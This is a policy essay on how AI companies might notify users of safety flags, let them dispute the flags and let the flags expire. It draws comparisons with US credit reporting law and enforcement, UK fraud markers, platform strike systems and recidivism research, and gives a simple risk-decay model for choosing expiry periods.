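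In September 2026, FinCEN and the regulators clarified that the law keeps a suspicious activity report confidential, but not the suspicion behind it. A bank may tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud and discuss the dates, amounts and people involved. It may do so even if a sensible customer could guess that a report exists.

The statement permits these conversations but creates no new duty for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026) overstates the statement's effect when it suggests that customers "may now be entitled" to a better explanation. The Cato Institute (2026) wants Congress to change the confidentiality rule itself and let banks decide what to share. That would help customers whose banks chose to share more, but a bank could still explain nothing.

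AI companies could use the same distinction. OpenAI could tell a banned user that it closed the account over possible violence, and summarise the conversations, without revealing whether it had contacted the police. The notice would have to look the same whether or not it had. If reported users got a shorter notice, for example, users would soon learn that a short notice meant OpenAI had reported them.

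### Five ways to disclose part of a flag

Courts in No Fly List cases have had to distinguish between levels of disclosure. In *Mohamed v. Holder et al*, a federal court asked whether the plaintiff had learned that he was on the list, which criteria the government had used, and how much factual detail he had received. A company could separate its disclosures in much the same way. It could also delay a notice or show the full record to an independent reviewer.

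| Form of disclosure | What the novelist would learn | What it gives away | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of a flag | "A safety flag affects your account" | That the company noticed something | Brief automated checks, as a minimum |
| Category | "The flag concerns possible violence" | Which kind of behaviour drew attention | Stricter filters, account-wide checks and weaker models |
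| Summary without detection details | "You asked repeatedly about poisons that are hard to detect" | Which conversations the company connected | Bans, suspensions and blocked safety identifiers |
| Delayed notice | The same summary, but later | Little that could disrupt an investigation that has ended | Police referrals and notes about possible violence |
| Full disclosure to an independent reviewer | The result of the review, once it is safe to share | Nothing to the user while the flag stays secret | Flags for violence during an investigation, and reports from other people |

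In serious cases, telling users that they have been flagged without naming the category is a bad compromise. A poisoner who learns of the flag knows enough to switch services, while an innocent novelist doesn't know whether to explain her book or check whether someone has hacked her account. Once a company has decided that it can safely reveal the flag, naming the category usually adds little risk and helps innocent users a lot.

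Telling the user the flag's category is enough for a temporary restriction, because the user can respond with general context, such as a job in network security. Giving only the category also avoids revealing which message crossed the threshold. A developer who keeps triggering a cybersecurity check may need more detail, and the company could name the relevant project or week without identifying the prompt.

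A banned user should get a summary, since they have to answer a specific accusation. The summary should describe what the user wrote and which rule it seemed to break. Repeating the user's words reveals little, because they already know what they typed. If the novelist's husband asked about the overdoses, a summary that mentions them would let her spot the mistake immediately. The summary should leave out the score, the threshold, any technical signals that linked the account to others, and anything that identifies a person who reported the user.

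Age estimates need almost no secrecy, because a teenager who learned which topics make an account look adult still could not produce an adult's passport.

Delayed notice suits police referrals best, provided the delay has an end date. A company could set a default such as 90 days and require someone outside the team that made the referral to approve any extension. Otherwise the delay could easily become permanent, because nobody at the company has much reason to reopen the file. If a note about possible violence never led to a referral, the company could tell the user after the note lapsed, unless a reviewer found that the danger remained. A patient attacker would learn something from this notice, but too late to avoid the original note.

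While a flag is secret, an independent reviewer can check the classifier's score, the full conversations and any outside reports. The reviewer might notice that two people were using one account, or that half the messages mentioned a detective, so the user may be writing fiction. But a novelist who doesn't know she has been flagged won't know to send her manuscript. Letting all users record context in advance would partly solve this. Review still can't replace eventually telling the user about the flag, because the user may be the only person who knows what information is missing.

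### Notes about suicide and mental health

The case for hiding a mental-health note is weaker, because telling the user doesn't risk tipping off an attacker. The timing and wording of the notice matter more. An automated email headed "You have been flagged for suicide risk" could frighten someone in a crisis, and could endanger them if an abusive partner reads their messages.

A better approach would be to tell all users in advance that such notes exist and let them read their own in their account whenever they choose. The note could be a plain summary, such as "In March, you talked about feeling hopeless". Users could add context, for example that they had been writing song lyrics or, after a crisis, that they now had a therapist. They would not be able to delete the note immediately, so it would still be available if the danger returned.

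During an acute crisis, the assistant should offer help first and explain the details of the record later. Human reviewers might occasionally need to delay access to a note, but keeping all such notes secret would treat every user with a low mood as too fragile to read about it. If the company plans to contact someone else, such as a parent or a trusted contact, it should normally tell the user first, so that the user can warn the company if that person would make things worse.

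Evidence from social networks is a poor guide here. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to platforms with more vulnerable users, and a removed Reddit post is very different from a note about wanting to die. OpenAI could test different notices with clinicians and people who have been through a crisis, starting with those who have recovered, and measure whether participants still felt able to ask for help.

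## How well does correction work in credit reporting?

Telling the crime novelist about a flag helps her only if she can get it corrected. Credit reporting is a good test of whether large companies correct their records about people, because Americans have had a legal right to dispute their credit files since 1971. Disputes fix many errors, but the companies often do little to investigate them.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

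Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are credit bureaus, which the law calls consumer reporting agencies. They keep files on most American adults, using data from banks, debt collectors and other "furnishers", and sell reports based on it to lenders, employers and landlords. The *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Federal Trade Commission, 2018) requires them to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of the government agencies that enforce the Act.

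Suppose a bank wrongly reports that the novelist missed several loan payments, and a lender refuses her a car loan because of it. The lender must tell her that a credit report contributed to the refusal, which bureau supplied it, and that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. She therefore learns about the record when it harms her, even if she never suspected an error. An employer that plans to reject her because of the report must give her a copy first.

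Her file must show where the information came from and who has recently received a report about her. Bureaus don't have to include risk scores in the file, but she can separately request her credit score and the main factors that lowered it.

Once she disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate it free of charge within 30 days, or within 45 if she sends relevant new information during those 30 days. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute to the bank, which must also investigate. The bureau must then correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*.

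If a consumer disputes an entry in her credit report and it can't be verified, the credit bureau must delete it, so she doesn't have to prove that the bank is wrong. This rule would suit AI flags well. Anthropic can keep a classifier's score for years after deleting the chat needed to verify it. Under the credit rule, Anthropic would have to delete such a score if the user disputed it.

A bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer that it has restored the entry. If the bureau keeps a disputed entry, she can add a statement of dispute, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Future reports that contain the entry must include her statement or a fair summary. She can also have the bureau send a correction to any lender that received the report in the previous six months,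 or any employer that received it in the previous two years. Separately, bureaus can report most negative information for only seven years.

The Act also allows delayed notice. A US government agency investigating whether someone should have access to classified information can withhold the credit report and the usual notices if, for example, disclosure would endanger a person or lead to the destruction of evidence. When the investigation ends or the reason for secrecy no longer applies, the agency must give the person the report, with any classified parts removed, and tell them about any decision based on it. A similar rule would work for flags about violence, because it ties secrecy to a specific danger.

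### Why a company's own flag is usually exempt

The Act wouldn't help the novelist if OpenAI flagged her and didn't share the flag. It covers reports that a bureau supplies to others, and it excludes reports solely about a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a consumer. This exclusion would probably still apply if OpenAI told her publisher what she had done on OpenAI's service. Without such an exclusion, a shop that told another shop about an unpaid bill might count as a credit bureau.

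If AI companies pooled their flags, the Act could apply. It defines a consumer reporting agency as anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to provide reports to third parties, whether for money or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". The information can concern a person's character or general reputation as well as their debts. A shared database of users flagged for violence could fit that description, even if an industry group ran it for free.

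The Act would also have to cover the database's purpose. Permitted purposes include credit, insurance and employment, as well as a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer starts. An AI company that checked the database before accepting a new subscriber would arguably have such a need, but a court might decide that signing up for a chatbot is too different from applying for a loan or renting a flat.

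The FTC has looked at what companies do with data, regardless of what they call themselves. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that staff had posed as customers to test dozens of information brokers. The FTC warned ten that seemed willing to sell data for purposes the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers. It also wrote to six websites that shared tenants' rental histories with landlords.

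If the Act did apply, a second AI company that rejected the novelist because of the database would have to tell her so and name the database. She could then see what OpenAI had reported and dispute it. But the exemption for risk scores might still prevent her from seeing a numerical estimate of how dangerous she was.

The Act would also require the database's operator to take reasonable care not to mix people up. Mithal described a case in which the FTC accused HireRight, which checks job applicants' backgrounds, of including the wrong person's records in its reports and listing the same criminal offence several times. HireRight agreed to pay $2.6 million. The operator of a pooled database of AI flags could easily make both mistakes, for instance by attributing a husband's questions to his wife or counting one set of conversations as several warnings.

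### How many errors do disputes fix?

The best evidence comes from a study the FTC published in 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers go through 2,968 credit reports. The FTC chose participants to match the general public in demographics and credit scores, and encouraged them to dispute any error that could affect their credit. The researchers then obtained new reports and recalculated the scores.

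| Result | Number of people | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially important error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had their credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | About 50 | 5% |

The people in the last row had probably been paying more for loans, or would have. Most of the other corrections made little difference. Only one participant in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

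Overall, 79% of the people who disputed something got a change, but this doesn't mean that 79% of them were right. The study treated any change as confirmation of an error, but bureaus must also delete information that they can't verify, so some accurate entries may have disappeared because a bank couldn't find its records. The study could also have missed errors that participants didn't recognise, or didn't want to correct because the mistake was in their favour.

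Unlike most people, participants had a trained researcher go through each report with them. Most of the confirmed errors involved credit accounts and debts sent to collection agencies, and a bank statement can often settle that kind of dispute. The novelist would have to dispute a judgement about her intentions, perhaps without seeing the record, so she should expect worse odds.

In 2015, the FTC published a follow-up on 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct, while 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop their disputes. A company that counts only open disputes will therefore miss many people who still think its records are wrong.

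Corrections usually lasted. The FTC found only two people whose deleted negative information later reappeared, about 1% of those whose reports had changed. AI companies may find it harder to make corrections last, because a novelist whose flag was removed can trigger it again with the next chapter.

### What counts as an investigation?

The Act requires a "reasonable" investigation, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which also enforces the Act, found that Equifax often did much less. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) reports that Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month and that the process for most disputes about debts was "almost entirely automated".

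Equifax typically reduced a dispute to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a short description, and sent these to the furnisher, the company that had supplied the disputed information. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code to confirm, change or delete the entry. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted that reply without review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

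Equifax staff didn't review most of the documents consumers submitted through its website, which broke the company's own policy. Equifax also rejected credible documents for reasons such as showing only part of an account number, and it didn't publish its criteria. People who disputed online had to choose from preset descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes. A similar menu for AI flags might offer "someone else used my account" but not "I was writing a novel".

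Equifax presumed a dispute was frivolous if the person had already disputed the same item twice within 90 days, unless they provided new information. The CFPB found that Equifax had no effective way to check whether people were disputing an item again because Equifax had failed to fix the error the first time. A toxicologist whose work kept triggering a classifier could face the same problem if an AI company limited repeat appeals.

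Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings and agreed to pay a $15 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. The order covers problems going back to October 2017. If Equifax received disputes at the same rate throughout that period, the penalty comes to about 23 cents per dispute. Investigating the disputes properly would cost far more, since Equifax would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each.

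The CFPB made similar allegations against Experian in a lawsuit filed in January 2025. It alleges that Experian routinely forwarded disputes to furnishers and accepted their answers, despite evidence that some furnishers were unreliable. It also alleges that Experian failed to recognise deleted debts when a new furnisher reported them, so the debts returned to people's reports. A court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence as of the CFPB's latest account, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

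Reviews of AI flags could easily have the same weakness. If a company responds to an appeal by running the same classifier on the same chats, it will probably get the same answer, just as a bank that checks the same faulty record will confirm the missed payment. A real investigation needs new evidence or a reviewer willing to disagree with the original result.

### Millions of complaints

People who think a bureau mishandled their dispute can complain to the CFPB. In 2025, it received 6.6 million complaints across all financial products, more than twice as many as in 2024. About 5.8 million of them concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In 2019, it received only about 150,000 such complaints.

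The nearly fortyfold increase in complaints probably doesn't reflect an equal decline in the accuracy of credit reports. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) attributes part of the increase to credit repair companies, advice on social media, and people who complain more than once. One session on the CFPB's website can also produce complaints against up to four companies. The CFPB expects AI agents to add to the strain on the complaint system and argues that people who abuse the system delay legitimate complaints.

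AI companies should expect the same problem, since their users already have a tool that can write a convincing appeal in seconds. A free appeals process could attract thousands of generated appeals, some from people the company was right to ban. Asking for specific evidence, such as a manuscript, would help less than it once did, because an AI model can write that too. Drafts dated before the flag would be more convincing.

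The bureaus respond poorly to complaints, even allowing for how many they receive. The CFPB found that they sent some nearly identical replies to more than 1,000 people each. By mid-2025, all three were taking more than 50 days on average to answer, close to the 60-day limit. About 90% of the people complaining said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau, but Equifax confirmed this in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Either many consumers were mistaken or untruthful, or the two bureaus had poor records of earlier disputes. Giving every appeal a reference number and sending the user a receipt would help prevent such disagreements.

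TransUnion and Experian have also sharply reduced the share of complaints that they resolve in the consumer's favour. By October 2025, TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before, according to an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica linked the change to the weakening of the CFPB under the current administration. It didn't find the same sharp drop at Equifax, which should also have been affected if the cause were a flood of bad complaints. However, Equifax was under a new CFPB order at the time, which may partly explain the difference.

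Companies may face less regulatory enforcement in future. The law firm Goodwin predicted in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) that the CFPB would limit any new enforcement actions to violations of the rules on furnishing data.

### Marked as a possible terrorist

Sergio Ramirez was trying to buy a car when he learned that TransUnion had marked him as a possible match for a name on a US Treasury list. The list includes terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. He had trouble getting a loan, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday because he was worried about the alert, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion* (2021).

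Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received letters from TransUnion about a potential match. They argued that TransUnion hadn't taken reasonable care to keep misleading alerts out of their files. They also argued that it hadn't provided their complete files on request or included a summary of their rights with every mailing. The Act lets people claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a financial loss, and juries can add punitive damages. The jury awarded each person almost $1,000 plus more than $6,000 in punitive damages (*U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Circuit Split*, 2021).

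The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors between January and July 2011. The Ninth Circuit appeals court still allowed all 8,185 to sue. It reasoned in *Sergio Ramirez v. Transunion LLC* that TransUnion's reckless handling of the information had exposed all of them to a real risk of harm.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision by five votes to four. To sue for damages in a federal court, a person must have suffered a "concrete" harm, and the court looked for one that resembled a harm American courts had traditionally recognised. It held that 1,853 people had suffered harm to their reputation, because sending a lender a report that labels someone a potential terrorist is similar to defamation. Defamation requires telling someone else, so the other 6,332 people, whose reports had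 not gone to lenders, had no such claim. On the complaints about the mailings, the court found that only Ramirez had shown any harm.

Justice Thomas wrote the dissent, joined by three liberal justices. According to the Federalist Society, he argued from the history of lawsuits over private rights. In his view, Congress had given each person a right to careful treatment by credit bureaus, and a violation of that right was enough for them to sue.

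The majority's rule fits awkwardly with the Act's purpose. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the disclosure rules let consumers find and correct errors before a bureau sends them to anyone. Yet most of the people whose alerts TransUnion hadn't yet sent couldn't get damages for its failure to follow those rules, even though any of them could have applied for a loan soon afterward and had the same experience as Ramirez.

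This is a serious obstacle for people whose flags never leave the AI company. Even if Congress gave the novelist a right to an accurate safety summary, she might not be able to sue for damages in federal court over an error in it. If OpenAI sent the same error to her publisher or the police, her case would be much more like those of the 1,853.

The comparison isn't exact, because TransUnion's alert affected no one until a lender saw it. An AI company uses its own flags, so a flag can harm a user even if the company never shares it. A novelist who lost her account could point to a concrete loss, but one who only got vaguer answers would struggle to show one.

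A law on internal flags should therefore not rely on users suing for damages. A regulator could inspect a sample of flags before anyone is harmed and order the company to correct any that are wrong. Under European law, people already have the right to get inaccurate data about them corrected without proving harm. Companies should also recheck a flag before sending it to anyone.

### Fraud markers in the UK

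Credit files mostly record facts about debts, whereas AI flags record suspicions. The databases run by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, are a closer equivalent. Banks, lenders and other members use them to share warnings about people they believe have committed fraud.

To record a marker, Cifas members must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and the evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", according to Gherson's *What is a CIFAS marker*. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5546403*, on a complaint about Audi, says the company didn't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt but did need to show more than "mere suspicion or concern". This standard would be a sensible minimum for any AI company that wanted to share a flag, and a classifier's score alone would be unlikely to meet it.

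People often learn about a marker only after a bank closes their account or refuses them credit, according to the law firm Setfords. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6096637* describes a man who discovered his after his bank told him it was closing his account. He asked Cifas for his data and found that Volkswagen's finance company had reported him over an application he said he hadn't made.

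To challenge a marker, a person first complains to the company that recorded it. If the company refuses to remove it, Cifas will review the case itself. The next step is usually the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and independent of both, although its rules exclude some complaints. Setfords warns that people can unknowingly damage their own case and should get legal advice first. The firm sells such advice, but a three-stage process is hard to follow for someone who has just lost their bank account.

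The Financial Ombudsman Service can order a firm to correct a record and pay compensation. In *DRN-5946650*, it decided that Santander had not been entitled to record a marker against a man who later had trouble remortgaging his home. Santander had to remove the marker and pay him £200 for the distress. Removing the marker was probably worth much more to him than the money.

Other complaints fail, as in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276164*. The ombudsman sympathised with a customer of the bank TSB but found the marker fair, explaining that the Cifas test "doesn't ask businesses to make judgements on each individual customer". An objective test makes decisions more consistent, but it would suit the novelist poorly if it let a reviewer count her questions about poisons and ignore why she asked them.

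Intent can still matter in fraud cases. The retailer Freemans recorded a marker against a woman for evading payment, and she found out when her employer interviewed her in a disciplinary process. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003511*, an investigator thought that Freemans hadn't shown intent to commit fraud and that the woman had more likely been in financial difficulty. The novelist needs someone to draw the same kind of distinction between what she did and what she meant to do.

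Scammers can also target people who are desperate to have a marker removed. Another man told the ombudsman that a bank had refused him a job because of a marker, and that he had then paid a scammer who promised to remove it. The investigator in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5865018* concluded that the lender had met the standard for recording the marker. A clear and free route to an appeal would have made the scammer's offer less tempting, whether or not the man was guilty of the original fraud.

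These decisions show that an outside body can review a private company's suspicions and order the company to withdraw them, without a trial. They are individual cases, so they aren't evidence of what share of Cifas markers are wrong.

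## When should a flag expire?

Correction helps people whose flags were wrong from the start. A flag that was right when the company placed it can also go out of date, because the user has stopped doing what caused it. Expiry removes these outdated flags, along with mistaken ones that may never reach a reviewer, like the crime novelist's. A flag for a first minor violation should probably lapse within about six months. Flags for serious violence need a scheduled review instead, because companies have too little data to choose a fixed end date.

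### How long a flag lasts and how long it matters

When a company flags someone, it can decide how long to keep the record separately from how long the record affects the user. YouTube does this. A channel that gets its first strike can't upload videos for a week, but the strike stays on the channel for 90 days. After the first week, the strike matters mainly if the channel breaks the rules again, since YouTube can terminate a channel that gets three strikes in the same 90 days.

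A flag should usually stop affecting the user before its record is deleted. A user might need the record of a lapsed flag to complain about it, and the company needs old records to learn how often flagged users cause trouble later. But a lapsed flag can affect the user again if a reviewer or a model sees it while making a new decision, so the company has to hide it from them.

A company also has to decide how far back it may look for violations. Meta's *Counting strikes* says that strikes on Facebook and Instagram expire after a year, and that Meta doesn't give strikes for most violating posts over 90 days old, or for more severe ones over four years old. AI companies could set a similar age limit when they run a new classifier over stored chats. Without one, research that the novelist did two years ago could lead to a flag that starts today.

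### Expiry as falling risk

A flag's effect should end when the flagged person is hardly more likely than anyone else to break the rules. Let h0 be the chance that a newly flagged user commits another violation in the next month, and let b be the same chance for an ordinary user. The difference between them is the excess risk. If it halves every H days, the chance after t days is:

h(t) = b + (h0 − b) × 2^(−t/H)

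The company then chooses a margin, d, the largest excess it is willing to ignore. The flag should lapse after H × log2((h0 − b)/d) days.

Suppose that h0 is 20%, b is 1%, d is 1% and H is 90 days. The excess starts at 19 percentage points and has to halve about 4.25 times to reach one point, so the flag should lapse after about 382 days. If H is 30 days instead, the flag should lapse after about 127 days.

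The half-life, H, affects when a flag should expire far more than the starting risk does. Doubling the starting risk to 40% adds only about 93 days to the original 382, while doubling the half-life adds 382 days.

Excess risk can fall even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one in five flagged users is a persistent offender with a 50% chance of a violation each month, and the rest have a 1% chance. Among those who get through three months without a violation, only about 3% are persistent offenders, because most of the persistent offenders have already been caught. A period without violations is therefore evidence about what kind of user someone is, but only if they had the opportunity to misbehave, so three months without opening ChatGPT shows very little.

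### The data a company would need

To estimate the half-life, a company would need the date of each flag, the user's later violations and amount of use, and data on violations and use for similar users without flags. It should count violations that a person has confirmed, not new flags. The novelist will keep triggering the classifier for as long as she writes about poisons, so her risk would not appear to fall during that time if the company counted flags.

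The restriction also affects the results, because users under a stricter filter may behave differently or have their attempts blocked. For mild restrictions, the company could release a random half of the users after three months and the rest after six, then compare the two groups. *Bad Credit, No Problem* used a similar existing difference in US credit reporting, where one type of bankruptcy record disappears after seven years and another after ten. Removing the record greatly increased credit scores and led to more borrowing, but had no effect on employment or earnings.

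This model works poorly for severe, rare harms. In the example above, about 200 of every 1,000 newly flagged users would commit a violation in the first month, which is enough to start estimating the curve. If one flagged user in 10,000 went on to attack someone, a group of 1,000 would probably include no attackers. The company might not hear about an attack, and a user who goes quiet may have lost interest or moved to another chatbot. Risk can also rise again, for instance after someone loses a job. The Tumbler Ridge attack came more than seven months after OpenAI banned the shooter's account.

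The margin also has to be much smaller when lives are at stake. Suppose a flagged user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone, an ordinary user's chance is negligible, and the company sets the margin at 1 in 100,000. The excess risk has to halve about 6.6 times to fall within that margin. If the company knows only that the half-life is between a month and a year, the formula gives an expiry time between 199 days and 6.6 years, which is too wide a range to be useful.

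A company should set a review date for each of these flags and let the flag lapse unless someone reads the conversations and gives a reason to keep it. Otherwise nobody has to decide whether to keep the flag, and the easiest course is to leave it in place forever.

### How quickly does risk fall?

Criminologists have measured this kind of curve for arrests. In *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura used 25 years of records on 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to find out how long someone had to stay out of trouble before an employer could reasonably ignore the arrest. They calculated the chance that a person who had not yet been rearrested would be, then compared it with the arrest rate for people of the same age.

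| First arrest | Age at arrest | Years until risk matched the general population's |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 18 | 3.8 |
| Aggravated assault | 18 | 4.3 |
| Robbery | 16 | 8.5 |
| Robbery | 18 | 7.7 |
| Robbery | 20 | 4.4 |

Employers generally pick an arbitrary limit, such as five or ten years, on how long a criminal record counts. For these groups, a five-year limit would be too long for burglary and too short for an 18-year-old's robbery. AI companies would make the same mistake if they used one expiry period for spam, hacking and violence flags.

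The answer also depends on which group flagged users are compared with. The general population includes other people with arrest records, so it is a less strict benchmark than people who have never been arrested. Blumstein and Nakamura did not expect the risk of the people they studied ever to fall to that of people never arrested, only to get close enough for an employer to accept. An AI company that required flagged users to pose no more risk than users who had never been flagged might therefore never lift a flag.

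These results were preliminary and came from one state, and the data excluded arrests elsewhere. An arrest is also much more serious than most violations of a chatbot's rules, so the number of years is a poor guide to how long a flag should last.

Social networks are a closer comparison, though their figures are much less detailed. Nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes don't violate the rules again in the next 60 days, according to *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023). Meta used this finding to justify warning people more and restricting them later, typically from the seventh violation. Its old system quickly imposed penalties such as 30-day blocks on posting.

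Bickert, a Meta vice president, took the figure to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. That may be true, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. About 20% broke the rules again within two months, which is probably well above the ordinary rate.

Some of the others may never have broken a rule. Meta lets first-time violators remove a strike by completing a short educational exercise, unless the violation is severe. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that about 2.4 million people did so over three months in early 2025. Over 35% of those who answered a survey chose "You misunderstood my post" as an explanation. If some of them were right, the group includes people who never posed more than ordinary risk.

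YouTube's figures cover a longer period. *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported in 2019 that 94% of those who got a first strike never got a second. *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reports that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never break the rules again. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because some of these people had only recently been warned or had stopped posting.

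Even so, YouTube's figures suggest that 382 days is too long for a first minor violation. With a starting risk of 20% a month and a half-life of 90 days, more than half of flagged users would eventually offend again. With a starting risk of 5%, the excess risk would lead about 18% to reoffend, close to YouTube's figure, and the flag should lapse after 180 days. Chatbot users may behave differently from people who post videos, but six months is a reasonable starting point until AI companies publish their own data.

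### What happens when records disappear

Deleting a record too early can also do harm, and most of the evidence comes from credit markets. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) studied Americans whose bankruptcies were removed from their credit reports after ten years. The law requires removal at that point, so the timing doesn't depend on the person's recent behavior.

The effect was largest for people who had rebuilt their credit the most. Those already between the 40th and 50th percentiles of credit scores moved past another 19% of the population on average, and their credit card limits rose by $1,800. But over the next few years, former bankrupts fell behind on payments more often than their pre-deletion scores predicted. This could mean that a ten-year-old bankruptcy still helps predict a person's risk, or that the additional credit caused them to fall behind.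 AI companies would face the same uncertainty if violations rose after they lifted a filter, because users would also have more opportunity to commit them.

Deletion can hurt people who never had a record. In February 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for everyone who owed less than about $5,000 in total, which was 21% of adults. Lenders could no longer tell these people apart from those with clean records. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) estimated how this changed lenders' predictions about each borrower. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among people who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

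The people who lost out mostly had clean records but otherwise resembled the defaulters, and they tended to be poorer. Similarly, if OpenAI could no longer tell which accounts had a history of dangerous requests, it might make ChatGPT more cautious with everyone who asks about poisons. Novelists who had never been flagged would then get vaguer answers, while previously flagged users would get better ones.

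However, Chile deleted records of recent defaults along with old ones, including most of the defaults that lenders could see. Its experience is therefore a good argument against deleting all flags at once, but a weak one against letting each flag expire when it is no longer informative.

Two American studies found smaller costs. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found no significant change in total credit when public records were removed from credit reports, although some people without a record lost credit while others gained it. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* found that removing bankruptcy flags greatly helped people who had been bankrupt, at a modest cost to society. Giving people a fresh start may justify a modest financial cost, but the calculation changes if removing a flag could lead to an attack rather than an unpaid loan.

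### What the law allows

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's seven-year limit, or ten years for bankruptcies, applies to credit bureaus but not to lenders' own records. Musto points out that a card company could apparently refuse someone because of a 12-year-old bankruptcy that involved one of its own cards. An AI company that uses its own flags is in the same position as that lender.

When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register keeps a record of the release for six months. The industry code of conduct for credit agencies such as SCHUFA allowed them to keep it for three years. In joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that private agencies can't keep this information for longer than the public register does. The court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*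 (2023) explains that the release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and a longer private record would get in the way.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited this ruling in a decision that MLex's *Schufa wins appeal in Germany in data retention case* reported in December 2025. The debtor had paid some bills up to 21 months late, and SCHUFA continued to report a "very critical" risk after he had paid. A lower court awarded him €500, but the federal court overturned the award because SCHUFA had got the information from his creditors, not from a public register, so keeping it did not circumvent an earlier deletion date.

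According to heise online's *Credit data storage*, the court considered the agencies' current code a generally fair balance. The code lets agencies keep data on a debt for three years after it is paid, or 18 months for a single debt if the agency learns of the payment within 100 days. But the judges held that people must be able to argue for a shorter period because of special circumstances. The same combination would suit AI flags well. With a published period, the company would not have to decide every case separately, and the novelist could still ask for her flag to end early because she had finished her book.

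The evidence used to justify expiry periods deserves more scrutiny. *Geltendmachung eines Anspruchs auf Löschung von Daten einer Wirtshaftsauskunftei* (2025) is a decision by Munich's appeal court (OLG München) about a man who took almost six years to pay a bill of about €463. The judges treated expiry as a question of risk over time. They accepted that the risk falls after someone pays, but found it still significantly elevated three years later, based on data from the credit agency SCHUFA and a KPMG analysis that SCHUFA had submitted. An AI company would also hold nearly all the evidence about its flags, so outsiders would need access to that data to check whether a period is justified.

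### How the AI companies compare

The table lists these periods alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column shows how long the excess risk would have to take to halve for each period to be right, using the first example's values (20%, 1% and 1%). The calculation assumes that the record affects the person for the whole period.

| Record or restriction | Period | Half-life that would justify it |
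|---|---|---|
| YouTube strike | 90 days | 3 weeks |
| Release from debts, German public register | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Meta strike | 1 year | 12 weeks |
| Text of a flagged chat (Anthropic) | Up to 2 years | 6 months |
| Settled debt reported by a creditor, Germany | Usually 3 years | 8 months |
| Most negative information, US credit reports | 7 years | 20 months |
| Classifier score for a flagged chat (Anthropic) | Up to 7 years | 20 months |
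| Bankruptcy, US credit reports | 10 years | 28 months |
| Enhanced safety filters (Anthropic) | Not stated | Unknown |
| Safety summary (OpenAI) | "Limited time" | Unknown |

Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, which is as long as American credit bureaus can report a missed loan payment. Credit reporting gives people more protection, because a consumer can see and dispute the missed payment. Keeping the scores that long would be hard to defend if they still affected users, but would do little harm if Anthropic used them only for research. It could then anonymise them, which it already reserves the right to do with data used for research or statistics.

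Anthropic describes its stricter filters as temporary and ends them after a period of good behaviour. This is the right structure, and Anthropic only needs to publish the length of that period. OpenAI's "limited time" for safety summaries is harder to assess because it could mean a few weeks, which could be too short for someone planning an attack, or several years, which would be too long for someone who went through one bad month.

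### When new evidence extends a flag

A new violation should extend a flag, because it shows that the risk hasn't fallen. But restarting the clock whenever a classifier reacts can keep innocent people flagged for years. In the earlier example, some users' harmless work triggers a false flag in 1% of conversations. If the novelist had one conversation a day and needed 382 days in a row without a flag, she would wait about twelve and a half years on average. With a 90-day clock, she would wait about five months.

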